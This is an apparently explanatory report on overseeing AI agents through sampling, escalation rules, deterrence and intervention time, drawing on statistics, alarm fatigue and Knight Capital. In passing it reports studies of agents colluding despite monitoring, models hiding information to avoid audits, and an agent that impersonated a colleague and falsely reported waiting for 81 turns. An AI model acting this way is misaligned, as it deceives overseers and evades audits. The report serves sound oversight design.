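The company would need to record every fault found after merging and the change that introduced it. Engineers can often find that change through the version history, which shows the pull request that last altered each line. They could then compare fault rates for changes that a person had commented on, approved without comment or never seen. The comparison should run for at least a year, because some faults take months to appear.

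The comparison would still mislead if people chose the safest changes for the lightest review, as a sensible company would. To avoid this, software could randomly pick half of the changes that the company is already willing to approve automatically and send them for careful human review as well. Under the same assumptions as before, 65 faults per 1,000 changes would get past the reviewers, compared with 100 in the other group. About 1,000 changes in each group would be enough to detect this difference if every fault came to light, and about 2,000 if only half did. The company averaged 7,000 pull requests a month.

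If the groups had similar numbers of faults, human review of such changes would be adding little to the tests and AI reviewers. If the reviewed group had 35 fewer faults per 1,000 changes, the company could compare that benefit with the time spent on review. The average pull request in April 2026 had about 290 lines, so people reading 400 lines an hour would spend roughly 20 hours for each fault they caught. That would be worthwhile for a fault that exposes customers' data but not for a misaligned button, so the record would also need to include how much harm each fault did.

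Such a trial would reveal little about riskier changes, because the company would be unwilling to leave them unreviewed. It also would not measure whether the code had become harder to maintain. To test that, researchers could time engineers as they modify code from both groups several months later. He et al. cite one controlled experiment that found no maintenance penalty for code written with AI help, and other studies that found growing complexity and more rewriting.

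## Sampling a fraction of actions for review

Sampling means examining a subset of actions chosen by a rule fixed in advance, often a random one. The reviewer of the 40 agents has time for only 960 of the day's 19,200 actions. Without a fixed rule, they would probably examine whatever came first or was easiest to read, and those actions might be quite different from the rest.

A company may sample its agents' actions to estimate how often they go wrong, to catch particular faults, or to deter misconduct. The same sample can serve one purpose well and another badly. A random sample of 960 actions estimates the fault rate about as precisely whether it comes from 19,200 actions or 1.92 million, but on average it contains 5% of the faults in the smaller set and 0.05% of those in the larger one. Deterrence also depends on whether the party under inspection has anything to lose if caught.

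### The chance of catching a fault

Let *p* be the share of actions that are faulty and *d* the detection probability. The reviewer then catches a fault in a randomly chosen action with probability *pd*, and catches nothing with probability 1 − *pd*. Over *n* independent actions,

chance of catching at least one fault = 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty, so the 40 agents produce about 19 faults a day.

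| Detection probability | Chance that 960 reviews catch at least one fault | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62% | about 3,000 |
| 50% | 38% | about 6,000 |
| 13.6% | 12% | about 22,000 |

The lowest detection probability is the share of planted dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. With that probability, the reviewer would need to examine more actions than the agents take in a day.

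A perfect reviewer with a 62% chance of catching at least one fault in a day still sees only about one of the day's 19 faults on average, and the other 18 go through. Sampling is more useful against a cause that keeps producing faults, because catching one fault and fixing its cause may prevent many more. If the fault rate stays the same, the perfect reviewer has a 99% chance of catching at least one fault within five days. At a detection probability of 13.6%, that chance falls to 48%.

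The formula also assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of recognising each faulty action. A reviewer who doesn't understand why a command is dangerous will probably approve every copy of it in the sample.

### What a clean sample shows

If a reviewer examines *n* actions and finds no faults, the true fault rate may still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the fault rate *p* at which a sample of *n* actions would contain no faults only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read that an operation has had no complications.

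If 960 reviews find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate, with 95% confidence, is 3 ÷ 960, or about 0.31%. At that rate, the 40 agents produce at most 60 faults a day. This assumes the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer recognises only 13.6% of them, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (960 × 0.136), or 2.3%, which allows about 440 faults a day. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed.

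Establishing a low fault rate takes a long time. To show that fewer than one action in 10,000 is faulty, a perfect reviewer would have to review 30,000 actions without finding a fault, which would take about 31 working days. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, specifies that the rule also requires independent events with a constant probability. If the company switched to a new model halfway through the month, the earlier reviews might no longer apply.

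Some statisticians object that the limit is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, if the 960 clean reviews covered ten equally common types of action, with 96 reviews each, the limit for each type would be 3.1%. Adding up the ten worst cases would give 600 faults a day, ten times the limit from pooling the same reviews.

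*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should include what they already know about the risk. A company with months of records from similar agents could do this, though an old model's record may be a poor guide to a new one.

### Acceptance sampling

In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, the Bell System engineers Dodge and Romig (1929) set out to protect buyers of manufactured parts with as little inspection as possible. Their method, now called acceptance sampling, applies to a lot, a group of similar items submitted together. An inspector examines a random sample and accepts the lot if the sample has no more defects than a set limit. Otherwise, the inspector examines every remaining item and corrects all the defects.

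Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give the example of a lot of 1,000 items in which the buyer tolerates 3% defects. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot that is exactly this bad, and they set it at 10%. The producer's risk is the chance that a lot of normal quality fails, where normal means 0.45% defects. All of these plans carry the same consumer's risk:

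| Items in sample | Defects allowed | Producer's risk | Average items inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

The smallest sample leads to the most work because more than a quarter of the normal lots fail, and the inspector must then check them in full. A sample of 170 needs the least inspection overall.

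A company could treat 1,000 of its agents' proposed file edits as a lot and hold them until a reviewer had checked a sample of 170. At 30 seconds per edit, the sample would take 85 minutes. If the lot failed, checking the other 830 edits would take about seven more hours. Dodge and Romig advise against mixing items made under different conditions, so edits from two different models should go into separate lots.

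The calculation assumes that the reviewer never overlooks a faulty edit. If the reviewer recognised only half of the faulty edits, a lot with 3% faults would pass about 52% of the time instead of 10%. If the reviewer recognised only 13.6% of them, the lot would pass about 97% of the time.

Dodge and Romig also state that their method isn't meant to ensure that every item conforms, and that it may not suit features of vital importance. A tolerance of 3% allows 30 bad edits in 1,000. If one in 1,000 of a day's 19,200 actions is faulty, a perfect reviewer who rejects the whole batch on finding a single fault would have to examine about 2,170 actions to have the same 90% chance of stopping it, which would take 18 hours.

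### Choosing where to look

Some actions can do more harm than others, so a company may want to review a larger share of some kinds. In stratified sampling, the company divides the actions into groups, called strata, reviews a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by the group's size.

Suppose the reviewer examines all 154 of the day's irreversible actions and uses the remaining 806 reviews on a random sample of the other 19,046. They find three faults among the irreversible actions and one in the sample. The sample covers about one in 24 of the other actions, so its single fault represents roughly 24, and the estimate for the whole day is 3 + 24, or 27. Applying the combined rate of four faults in 960 reviews to the whole day would wrongly give 80, because it would also scale up the three faults among the irreversible actions, which were all reviewed.

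In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the error in an audit's accuracy estimate depends on how the checks are divided. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to test questions with known solutions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated thousands of audits. The true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 checks divided equally among the groups, the typical error in the estimate was 4.56 percentage points. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.46 points.

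Neyman allocation, which assigns more checks to large strata with varied results, had an error of 2.41 points, but an auditor would have to know in advance how much the results varied. By the standard formula, a plain random sample of 200 answers would have an error of about 2.8 points. Good strata therefore helped a little, but dividing the checks equally among them was worse than using no strata. The model's confidence did not have to be accurate, because it was used only to sort the answers.

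Targeted review catches more errors than random review if the targets are well chosen. *EviSearch* (2026) describes agents that extract results from clinical trials into a table and send the cells they disagree on to people for review. These cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised the table's accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cells raised it to 93.0%.

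But the targeted cells would give a misleading estimate of the error rate, because about 27% of them were wrong, compared with 8.3% of the whole table. The other cells contained 60% of the errors, and a company that reviewed only the targeted cells would have no way to know this. Risk-weighted sampling avoids both problems by giving every action some chance of selection and riskier actions a higher chance. To estimate the error rate, the reviewer then weights each error by one divided by that action's chance of selection.

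Researchers who audit agents' records already do something similar. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software that runs agents, generally had annotators read 60 runs without full marks and 20 with them for each combination of model and software. It also recorded each run's chance of selection so that anyone could correct for the imbalance. *OpenClawBench* (2026) sampled by type of event so that reviewers would see rare types as well as common, easy ones. In one of its audits, two people separately judged whether something had gone wrong in each of 140 runs. They agreed on only 84.3% of the runs, so an estimated fault rate depends partly on who reviews them.

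An AI model could also judge every action, with people checking just enough of its verdicts to correct for its mistakes. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge. Even under ideal assumptions, only six needed fewer human checks than random auditing, and on a second set of questions none did. The correction is more fragile when faults are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty, and the judge flags 90% of faulty actions and 1.1% of harmless ones. A company that believed the judge flagged only 1% of harmless actions would estimate about twice as many faults as there were.

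### Sampling whole sessions

Sometimes actions are harmful only in combination. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the example of a thief who takes a little nuclear material at a time until there is enough for a bomb. Similarly, an agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder and, half an hour later, publish everything in that folder. Each action could look routine by itself.

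Suppose a reviewer needs to see two particular actions from the same session. If the reviewer examines a random 5% of individual actions, the chance of seeing both is 0.25% (5% × 5%). If the reviewer instead reads a random 5% of sessions from start to finish, the chance is 5%, and the reviewer sees the two actions in context.

Recent human audits have sampled whole records for this or similar reasons. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), experts reviewed 313 complete runs by agents that operate software through its buttons and menus. The runs contained 3,487 steps, about a tenth of those available. For *CAVEAT* (2026), researchers read the records of 200 shopping tasks from the user's request to the final order. They noted whether the agent had looked at the best product for the user and why it had stopped searching, which they could not have learned from the order alone.

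When faults cluster, a reviewer who reads whole sessions is more likely to miss all of them than one who picks the same number of actions separately. The 40 agents produce 320 agent-hours of work a day, each with 60 actions, and the reviewer can read 16 of those agent-hours. If all 19 faults occur in the same agent-hour, the reviewer has a 5% chance of choosing it and seeing every fault. A reviewer who picks 960 actions separately has a 62% chance of seeing at least one.

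Clustering also makes a clean sample less informative. If the reviewer finds no faults in 16 agent-hours, up to about 17% of all agent-hours could still contain some. Applying the rule of three to the 960 actions as if they were independent would give an upper limit of 0.31% on the share of faulty actions, which could be far too low if every action in a bad hour is faulty.

A company that doesn't know which pattern to expect can split the review between single actions and whole agent-hours. With 480 single actions and eight agent-hours, the reviewer would have about a 40% chance of finding the bad hour and a 2.5% chance of seeing both halves of the data leak. When a single action looked odd, the reviewer could read the rest of its session.

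### When random checks deter

Deterrence requires a different analysis because the inspected party may respond to the checks. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a game between a citizen and an inspector. The citizen gains by breaking a rule but loses more than that gain if the inspector checks. The inspector loses a little with each check and earns a reward for catching a violation. If the inspector always checks, the citizen obeys. Checking is then a waste, so the inspector stops, and the citizen starts breaking the rule again. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random.

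Breaking the rule stops being worthwhile when

inspection rate ≥ gain ÷ penalty

A passenger who saves €3 by travelling without a ticket and risks a €60 fine will buy a ticket if inspectors check at least 5% of passengers. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for inspectors who sometimes miss a violation. If they recognised only 13.6% of invalid tickets, the fine would have to rise to about €440 to have the same effect.

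In this outcome, the citizen commits violations at a rate equal to the cost of a check divided by the reward for a catch. If a check costs €2 and a catch is worth €100, 2% of passengers will travel without tickets. A higher fine does not change this rate, because inspectors respond by checking less often. But Ishikawa and Fontanari found that large penalties do reduce violations in simulated populations of limited size, where people copy others who are doing better.

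An inspector can also do better by announcing a rate of random checks and sticking to it. Von Stengel analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of checks and commits to using them at random. The inspected party then obeys as long as any checks remain, and starts breaking the rules once they run out. If a reviewer used up all 960 reviews by mid-afternoon, anyone who had counted them could break the rules that evening without being checked.

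All of this assumes that the inspected party knows about the checks, can choose to comply and loses something if caught. These assumptions fit an employee who might misuse an agent, but not an agent that misreads its instructions, because it has not chosen to break a rule and no rate of inspection will deter it.

Theories of deterrence might fit an agent that misbehaves because training has rewarded it for doing so. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of criminal deterrence to training. In its model, an AI system has an incentive to behave well if the chance of an audit times the difference in reward exceeds the benefit of misbehaving. "Incentive" here means only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and the paper does not claim that the system thinks about rewards. On this account, auditing a deployed agent changes its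 later behaviour only if the developer uses the findings to train it.

Telling agents about the checks may do little to change their behaviour. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that agents generally colluded only slightly less when warned that someone would monitor their behaviour or reasoning. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models would choose honest or misleading reports. When given the payoffs, the models overwhelmingly hid information if the report affected the chance of an audit, and told the truth if it did not. They told the truth much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit rule.

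This is a reason not to use an agent's own account of its work to choose which actions a person samples. In a simulation for the same paper, guaranteeing every report at least a 10% chance of an audit made honesty the best choice in 98.4% of cases. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by warning signs, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

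### A single irreversible act

Sampling is least useful against a single act that nobody can undo. If one of the day's 19,200 actions deletes the only copy of a customer database, a reviewer who checks a random 5% of actions and recognises 70% of such faults has a 3.5% chance of catching it. Catching it helps only if the review happens before the command runs. Because the fault occurs once, the reviewer can't catch a later repeat, and if it was a mistake, the prospect of review could not have deterred it.

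Sampling is also an impractical way to show that such acts are rare enough. If one action in a million had this effect, the 40 agents would cause a disaster every 52 days on average. A perfect reviewer would need three million clean reviews to show the rate was lower, which would take more than 12 years of working days.

It is better to review all 154 irreversible actions, if software can identify them before they run. The 806 random reviews of the remaining actions partly check that software. If the software missed ten irreversible actions in a day, the reviewer would have about a 35% chance of seeing at least one of them.

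## Escalation of selected cases to a person

Escalation means sending a person only the cases that the agent or an automated check has flagged. Reviewing all 154 irreversible actions is a simple form of it. If the flagging is accurate, the reviewer sees far more faults in the same hours than with random sampling. However, the reviewer never sees faults in unflagged actions, whereas random sampling gives every action a known chance of review.

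### The reject rule

A machine that can either act or hand a case to a person has to weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of a review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, trace the optimal rule for this choice to C. K. Chow, an early researcher on machines that recognise printed characters. If *p* is the probability that an action is faulty, *E* the cost of a fault and *R* the cost of a review, letting the action through costs *p* × *E* on average. A reviewer who always recognises a fault makes escalation worthwhile when

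*p* > *R* ÷ *E*

Suppose 30 seconds of a reviewer's time costs €0.25. If a bad file edit costs €25 to repair, the agent should escalate edits with more than a 1% chance of being faulty. For a payment that could lose €2,500, the threshold is 0.01%.

A reviewer who misses some faults raises the threshold for escalation. If the reviewer detects a fault with probability *d*, a review prevents only a share *d* of the expected loss, so the threshold becomes *R* ÷ (*d* × *E*). For the file edit, it rises to 1.4% if the reviewer recognises 70% of faults, and to 7.4% if they recognise only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. A company with weak reviewers should therefore send them fewer cases.

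The rule requires an accurate value for *p*. If a check gives many actions a 1% chance of being faulty, about 1% of them should be faulty. Chatrath and colleagues point out that a company can do without this accuracy if it sets the threshold by trial on past cases. The scores then only have to rank riskier cases above safer ones.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case sent for review. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) explains that a constant penalty doesn't account for a person being good at some cases and bad at others. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel had addressed this in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) by introducing learning to defer. The system learns from examples of the person's decisions as well as from the right answers, and hands over the cases where the person is likely to do better.

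*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a common form of the cost:

cost of deferring = α × (1 if the person is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

Here α is the weight on the person's errors and β is the fixed penalty for consulting them. Suppose every error counts as 1 and a consultation as 0.03. An agent has a 10% chance of error on both a refund and an unusual tax question. If the reviewer is wrong about 2% of refunds, deferring the refund gives an average loss of 0.05, compared with 0.10 if the agent handles it. If the reviewer is wrong about 15% of unusual tax questions, deferring gives an average loss of 0.18, so the agent should answer the question itself. Chow's rule would treat the two cases alike because the agent's chance of error is the same in both.

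In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train the system to answer and to defer in a single process, in effect by adding "ask the expert" to its possible answers. A company that rents its model from a developer usually can't retrain it this way. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes an alternative that keeps the existing model fixed and trains a separate part only to decide when to defer.

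In the *Predict Responsibly* experiments, systems that learned to defer were more accurate at every deferral rate than systems with an ordinary reject option. The best of them also beat the decision maker alone and an ordinary classifier alone. But the method needs records of how the person decides, which take reviewer time to collect, and a tired reviewer late in the day may decide differently from what those records show.

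### Filtering the forty agents' actions

Suppose an automated check flags 90% of the 40 agents' faulty actions and 4% of their sound ones. At the earlier rate of one faulty action in 1,000, it flags about 17 of the day's 19 faults. It also flags about 767 sound actions, for a total of 784 alerts. The precision of the alerts, or the share that flag actual faults, is 17 ÷ 784, which is about 2.2%.

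Reviewing the alerts at 30 seconds each takes about six and a half hours, within the reviewer's capacity of 960 reviews a day. If the reviewer recognises 70% of the faults among the alerts, they catch about 12 of the day's 19 faults. At the same rate, reviewing 960 cases at random would catch fewer than one.

The reviewer still has to pick out one real fault from about 45 alerts, which exposes them to the low-prevalence effect, so a detection probability of 70% may be optimistic. At 13.6%, the reviewer would catch two or three faults a day and dismiss the other 14 or 15 after reviewing them.

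Moving the threshold trades missed faults against false alerts. The table applies signal detection theory to the check's scores.

| Sound actions flagged | Faults flagged | Alerts per day | Real faults among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 206 | 15 | 7.1% |
| 4% | 90% | 784 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 24% | 99% | about 4,600 | 19 | 0.4% |

Compared with the first row, the second requires 4.8 more hours of review a day and includes nearly three more faults among the escalated cases. The third would require another 32 hours a day and four more reviewers, but would add fewer than two faults.

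Precision also falls as the agents improve. If only one action in 10,000 were faulty, the same check would still raise about 770 alerts a day, but fewer than two would be real. For half the alerts to be real at the original fault rate, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 sound actions.

A second check can filter out false alerts, which is why Claude Code's Auto mode uses two passes. If the second check kept 95% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, the reviewer would receive about 93 alerts a day, 16 of them real. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two language models with similar training may well misclassify the same command.

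### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Intensive care units have used automatic alarms for decades and receive a large volume of false alerts. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five units of a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms alone averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

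Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Movement caused some of these, and even brushing teeth can set off an alarm for a stopped heart. Many of the correct alarms were no use either. In 93% of the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, the rhythm ended too soon to need treatment.

An alarm can be correct even when it isn't actionable, which means that it doesn't require anyone to intervene. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that classed 70.8% of alarms as valid and 15.3% as false. But *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports an older count of 2,176 alarms, of which 5.5% led to a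 change in treatment. An alert about an AI agent can also be correct but useless, for example if it reports a command that broke a rule but only deleted an empty folder.

Alarm fatigue is a loss of responsiveness caused by too many alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose heart stopped in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on duty remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. In a survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff in 2005 and 2006, cited in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, 81% said that nuisance alarms were frequent, and 78% said that reduced trust in alarms led clinicians to disable them inappropriately.

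The evidence on how many alarms are false is much stronger than the evidence on how false alarms affect people. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure nurses' responses, and the survey recorded opinions. Nurses hear alarms while caring for patients, whereas an agent's reviewer gets alerts that stay open until answered, as approval prompts do, so the greater risk is that the reviewer will dismiss them reflexively. In the heart-rhythm data, 11% of the alarms were real, compared with 2.2% of the alerts in the 40-agent example, so the reviewer has even less reason to take each one seriously.

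Reducing the number of alarms may not be enough. In one pilot project, a cardiac unit switched off several types of alarm, delayed another by ten seconds and gave its nurses standard training, but these changes were insufficient to improve alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*).

### When the agent stops itself

An agent can also escalate a case by stopping to ask a person. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

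These questions may partly make up for the lower rate of human oversight on difficult work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from the same study that 87% of tool calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with only 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments. Complex tasks offer more choices, so an agent could ask about a user's preferences twice as often without being any better at noticing its own mistakes. It also has no reason to ask when it has misread its goal but is confident that it understood.

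*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an extreme case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 19 runs, an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in only 29 runs (31%), and none of the responses to these flags fully removed the error.

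These rates make agents look worse at catching mistakes than they are, because the study covered only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed its error and recovered would probably have succeeded and never entered the sample. A language model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check the annotations. Still, the results show that an agent can have the decisive evidence and not raise an alert.

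### Two systems with nearly the same accuracy

How much review an agent needs depends on whether its doubts fall on the cases it gets wrong. Chatrath and colleagues tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. A person would review every verdict below a confidence threshold, and the software would accept the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

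share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of cases right, rather than testing real reviewers. They chose each system's threshold on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if they could conclude with 95% confidence that overall reliability was at least 76%.

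Working alone on the first half, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to meet the target and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's estimated reliability was also slightly higher, at 85.6% to GPT-5.4's 82.8%.

The difference came from how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, counting ties as half. Chance is 50%, so neither model's confidence was an especially good guide to its errors. Across all 16 systems, how well confidence separated right from wrong answers had almost no relation to accuracy.

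The gap between the two systems also depends heavily on the assumed quality of the reviewers:

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | Review needed for GPT-5.4 | Review needed for Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the two systems need almost the same amount of review. With weaker reviewers, each review adds less reliability, so a system that sends the wrong cases needs many more reviews. The assumption that reviewers are equally accurate on every case is also doubtful, because the cases an AI system is unsure about are probably harder for people too.

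Some of the gap may arise because systems tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, so the threshold for review can move only in jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct. Yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

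Meeting the target also left many errors that no person would see. By the formula, about 16% of the verdicts accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were wrong, and 22% of those from GPT-5.4 were. For Sonnet 5, that is about 43 of the 54 errors expected to remain in the 375 test cases.

### Checking what the software did not flag

The main objection to escalation is that errors the software does not recognise never reach a person. In the 40-agent example, the check misses about two faults a day, and the reviewer cannot find them by reading the alerts more carefully. The clean alerts may even reassure the reviewer. If a company counts only the faults its reviewer confirms, that count would fall whether the agents improved or the check stopped recognising a common fault.

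The reviewer can tell these apart by checking a random sample of unflagged actions. Reviewing 784 alerts a day leaves time for 176 more reviews. If a new kind of fault appeared in 2% of the unflagged actions, a reviewer who could recognise it would have a 97% chance of finding an example on the first day. The software should mix the sampled actions in with the alerts without labelling them, or the reviewer may skim them.

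The sample is much worse at measuring a small miss rate. The two missed faults are among about 18,400 unflagged actions, so even a perfect reviewer would find one only about every 54 working days. If the reviewer found none in the first 20 days, then by the rule of three there could still be nearly 16 missed faults a day. Since the alerts contain 17 faults a day, the company could not rule out that its check was missing almost half of all faults.

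The company can estimate the miss rate faster by planting known faults. If it put 100 of them through the check and the check missed ten, the true miss rate for faults of that sort would probably lie between 5% and 18%. But the company can plant only faults that someone has thought of, and the objection is most serious for faults that no one has thought of. Random review can find those if they are common enough and the reviewer recognises them.

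The company could also add a check that uses different information from the agent's. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewing model, reading the evidence the agents had ignored, could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs. They based this estimate on reading the records and did not rerun the agents with such a model. They also cite research finding that a verifier with the same information as the agent adds little.

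### Irreversibility as a trigger

A rule can escalate an action based on its type, without estimating how likely it is to be wrong. For example, a company might require approval for every payment or deletion. This follows the logic of Chow's rule, since even a tiny chance of error justifies a review when the error would do great harm. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose writing human checkpoints into an application's specification, so that the surrounding software enforces them instead of relying on the agent to stop itself.

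Such a rule could have helped with the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner. In 98 actions, the agent made only two changes outside its own work, the new account name and the message to the wrong person. With a checkpoint for external changes, a person would have seen both, however confident the agent was. A rule limited to irreversible actions might have missed the renaming, because an administrator can change an account name back. Neither rule would have ended the 81 turns of waiting, which required a limit on how long an agent may go without progress.

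An action's irreversibility indicates how bad a mistake would be, but not whether there is one. If irreversible actions are faulty as often as the rest, the 154 in a day contain about one fault a week. The reviewer would approve nearly a thousand sound actions for every bad one, and could easily start approving out of habit. The other 99% of faults are in reversible actions, which the rule doesn't send to the reviewer. Some of these faults can do a great deal of harm before anyone reverses them, such as a wrong price that thousands of customers pay.

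The different kinds of review also share the same hours. The 784 alerts and 154 irreversible actions overlap slightly and come to about 932 reviews a day, which leaves time for 28 random checks. Those 932 reviews would keep the reviewer busy 97% of the time, and alerts arriving at random would take about 17 minutes to clear. Setting the check to flag only 1% of sound actions would leave time for almost 580 more random checks a day and shorten the queue, but the check would miss between two and three more faults a day.

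## When harm is done before a person can act

A reviewer with an empty queue and only one agent to watch can still be too late. A computer can delete a folder in a tenth of a second, while a person needs several tenths just to choose which of two keys to press. Hiring more reviewers helps when there are too many actions to review, but twenty people watching the same agent would not stop that deletion. In the formula for corrected faults, extra reviewers raise coverage, whereas the agent's speed lowers *r*, the share of recognised faults that someone can still correct.

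### The intervention-time condition

A person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until irreversible harm

The time until harm and the time until correction are both measured from the moment the fault occurs. Suppose an agent puts a wrong price on a shop's website at 10:00, and the warehouse ships the first underpriced order at 10:30. An employee sees a customer's puzzled message at 10:12, finds the cause by 10:20, gets a manager's permission at 10:28 and corrects the price at 10:29. The response takes 29 minutes, which leaves one minute to spare. Changing the price took only one of those minutes, so a faster way to do it could save at most a minute, while an alarm at 10:01 would save eleven. Any time the case spends in a reviewer's queue also counts towards the total.

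Often the harm builds up gradually, with no single deadline. The right-hand side is then the time until the loss exceeds what the company can accept. If underpriced orders cost a shop €1,000 a minute and it can afford to lose €20,000, it has 20 minutes.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, because a person who acts in time may still do the wrong thing.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

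Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The times below are Eastern and come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings.

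| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Technicians install new code in stages and miss one of eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and old code on the eighth server sends orders without stopping |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

In those 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. At that average rate, a firm willing to lose $50 million would have had five minutes to intervene.

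Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes passed after the problem had been noticed. The account holding the positions contained trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the orders continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old code on those servers too.

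The internal system sent 97 emails before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Someone who understood the first email would have had 89 minutes to act before the unwanted trading began.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance saves time because staff can disconnect the system once they know something is badly wrong, and look for the cause afterwards. An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would probably have stopped the orders almost immediately.

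### Five seconds in May 2010

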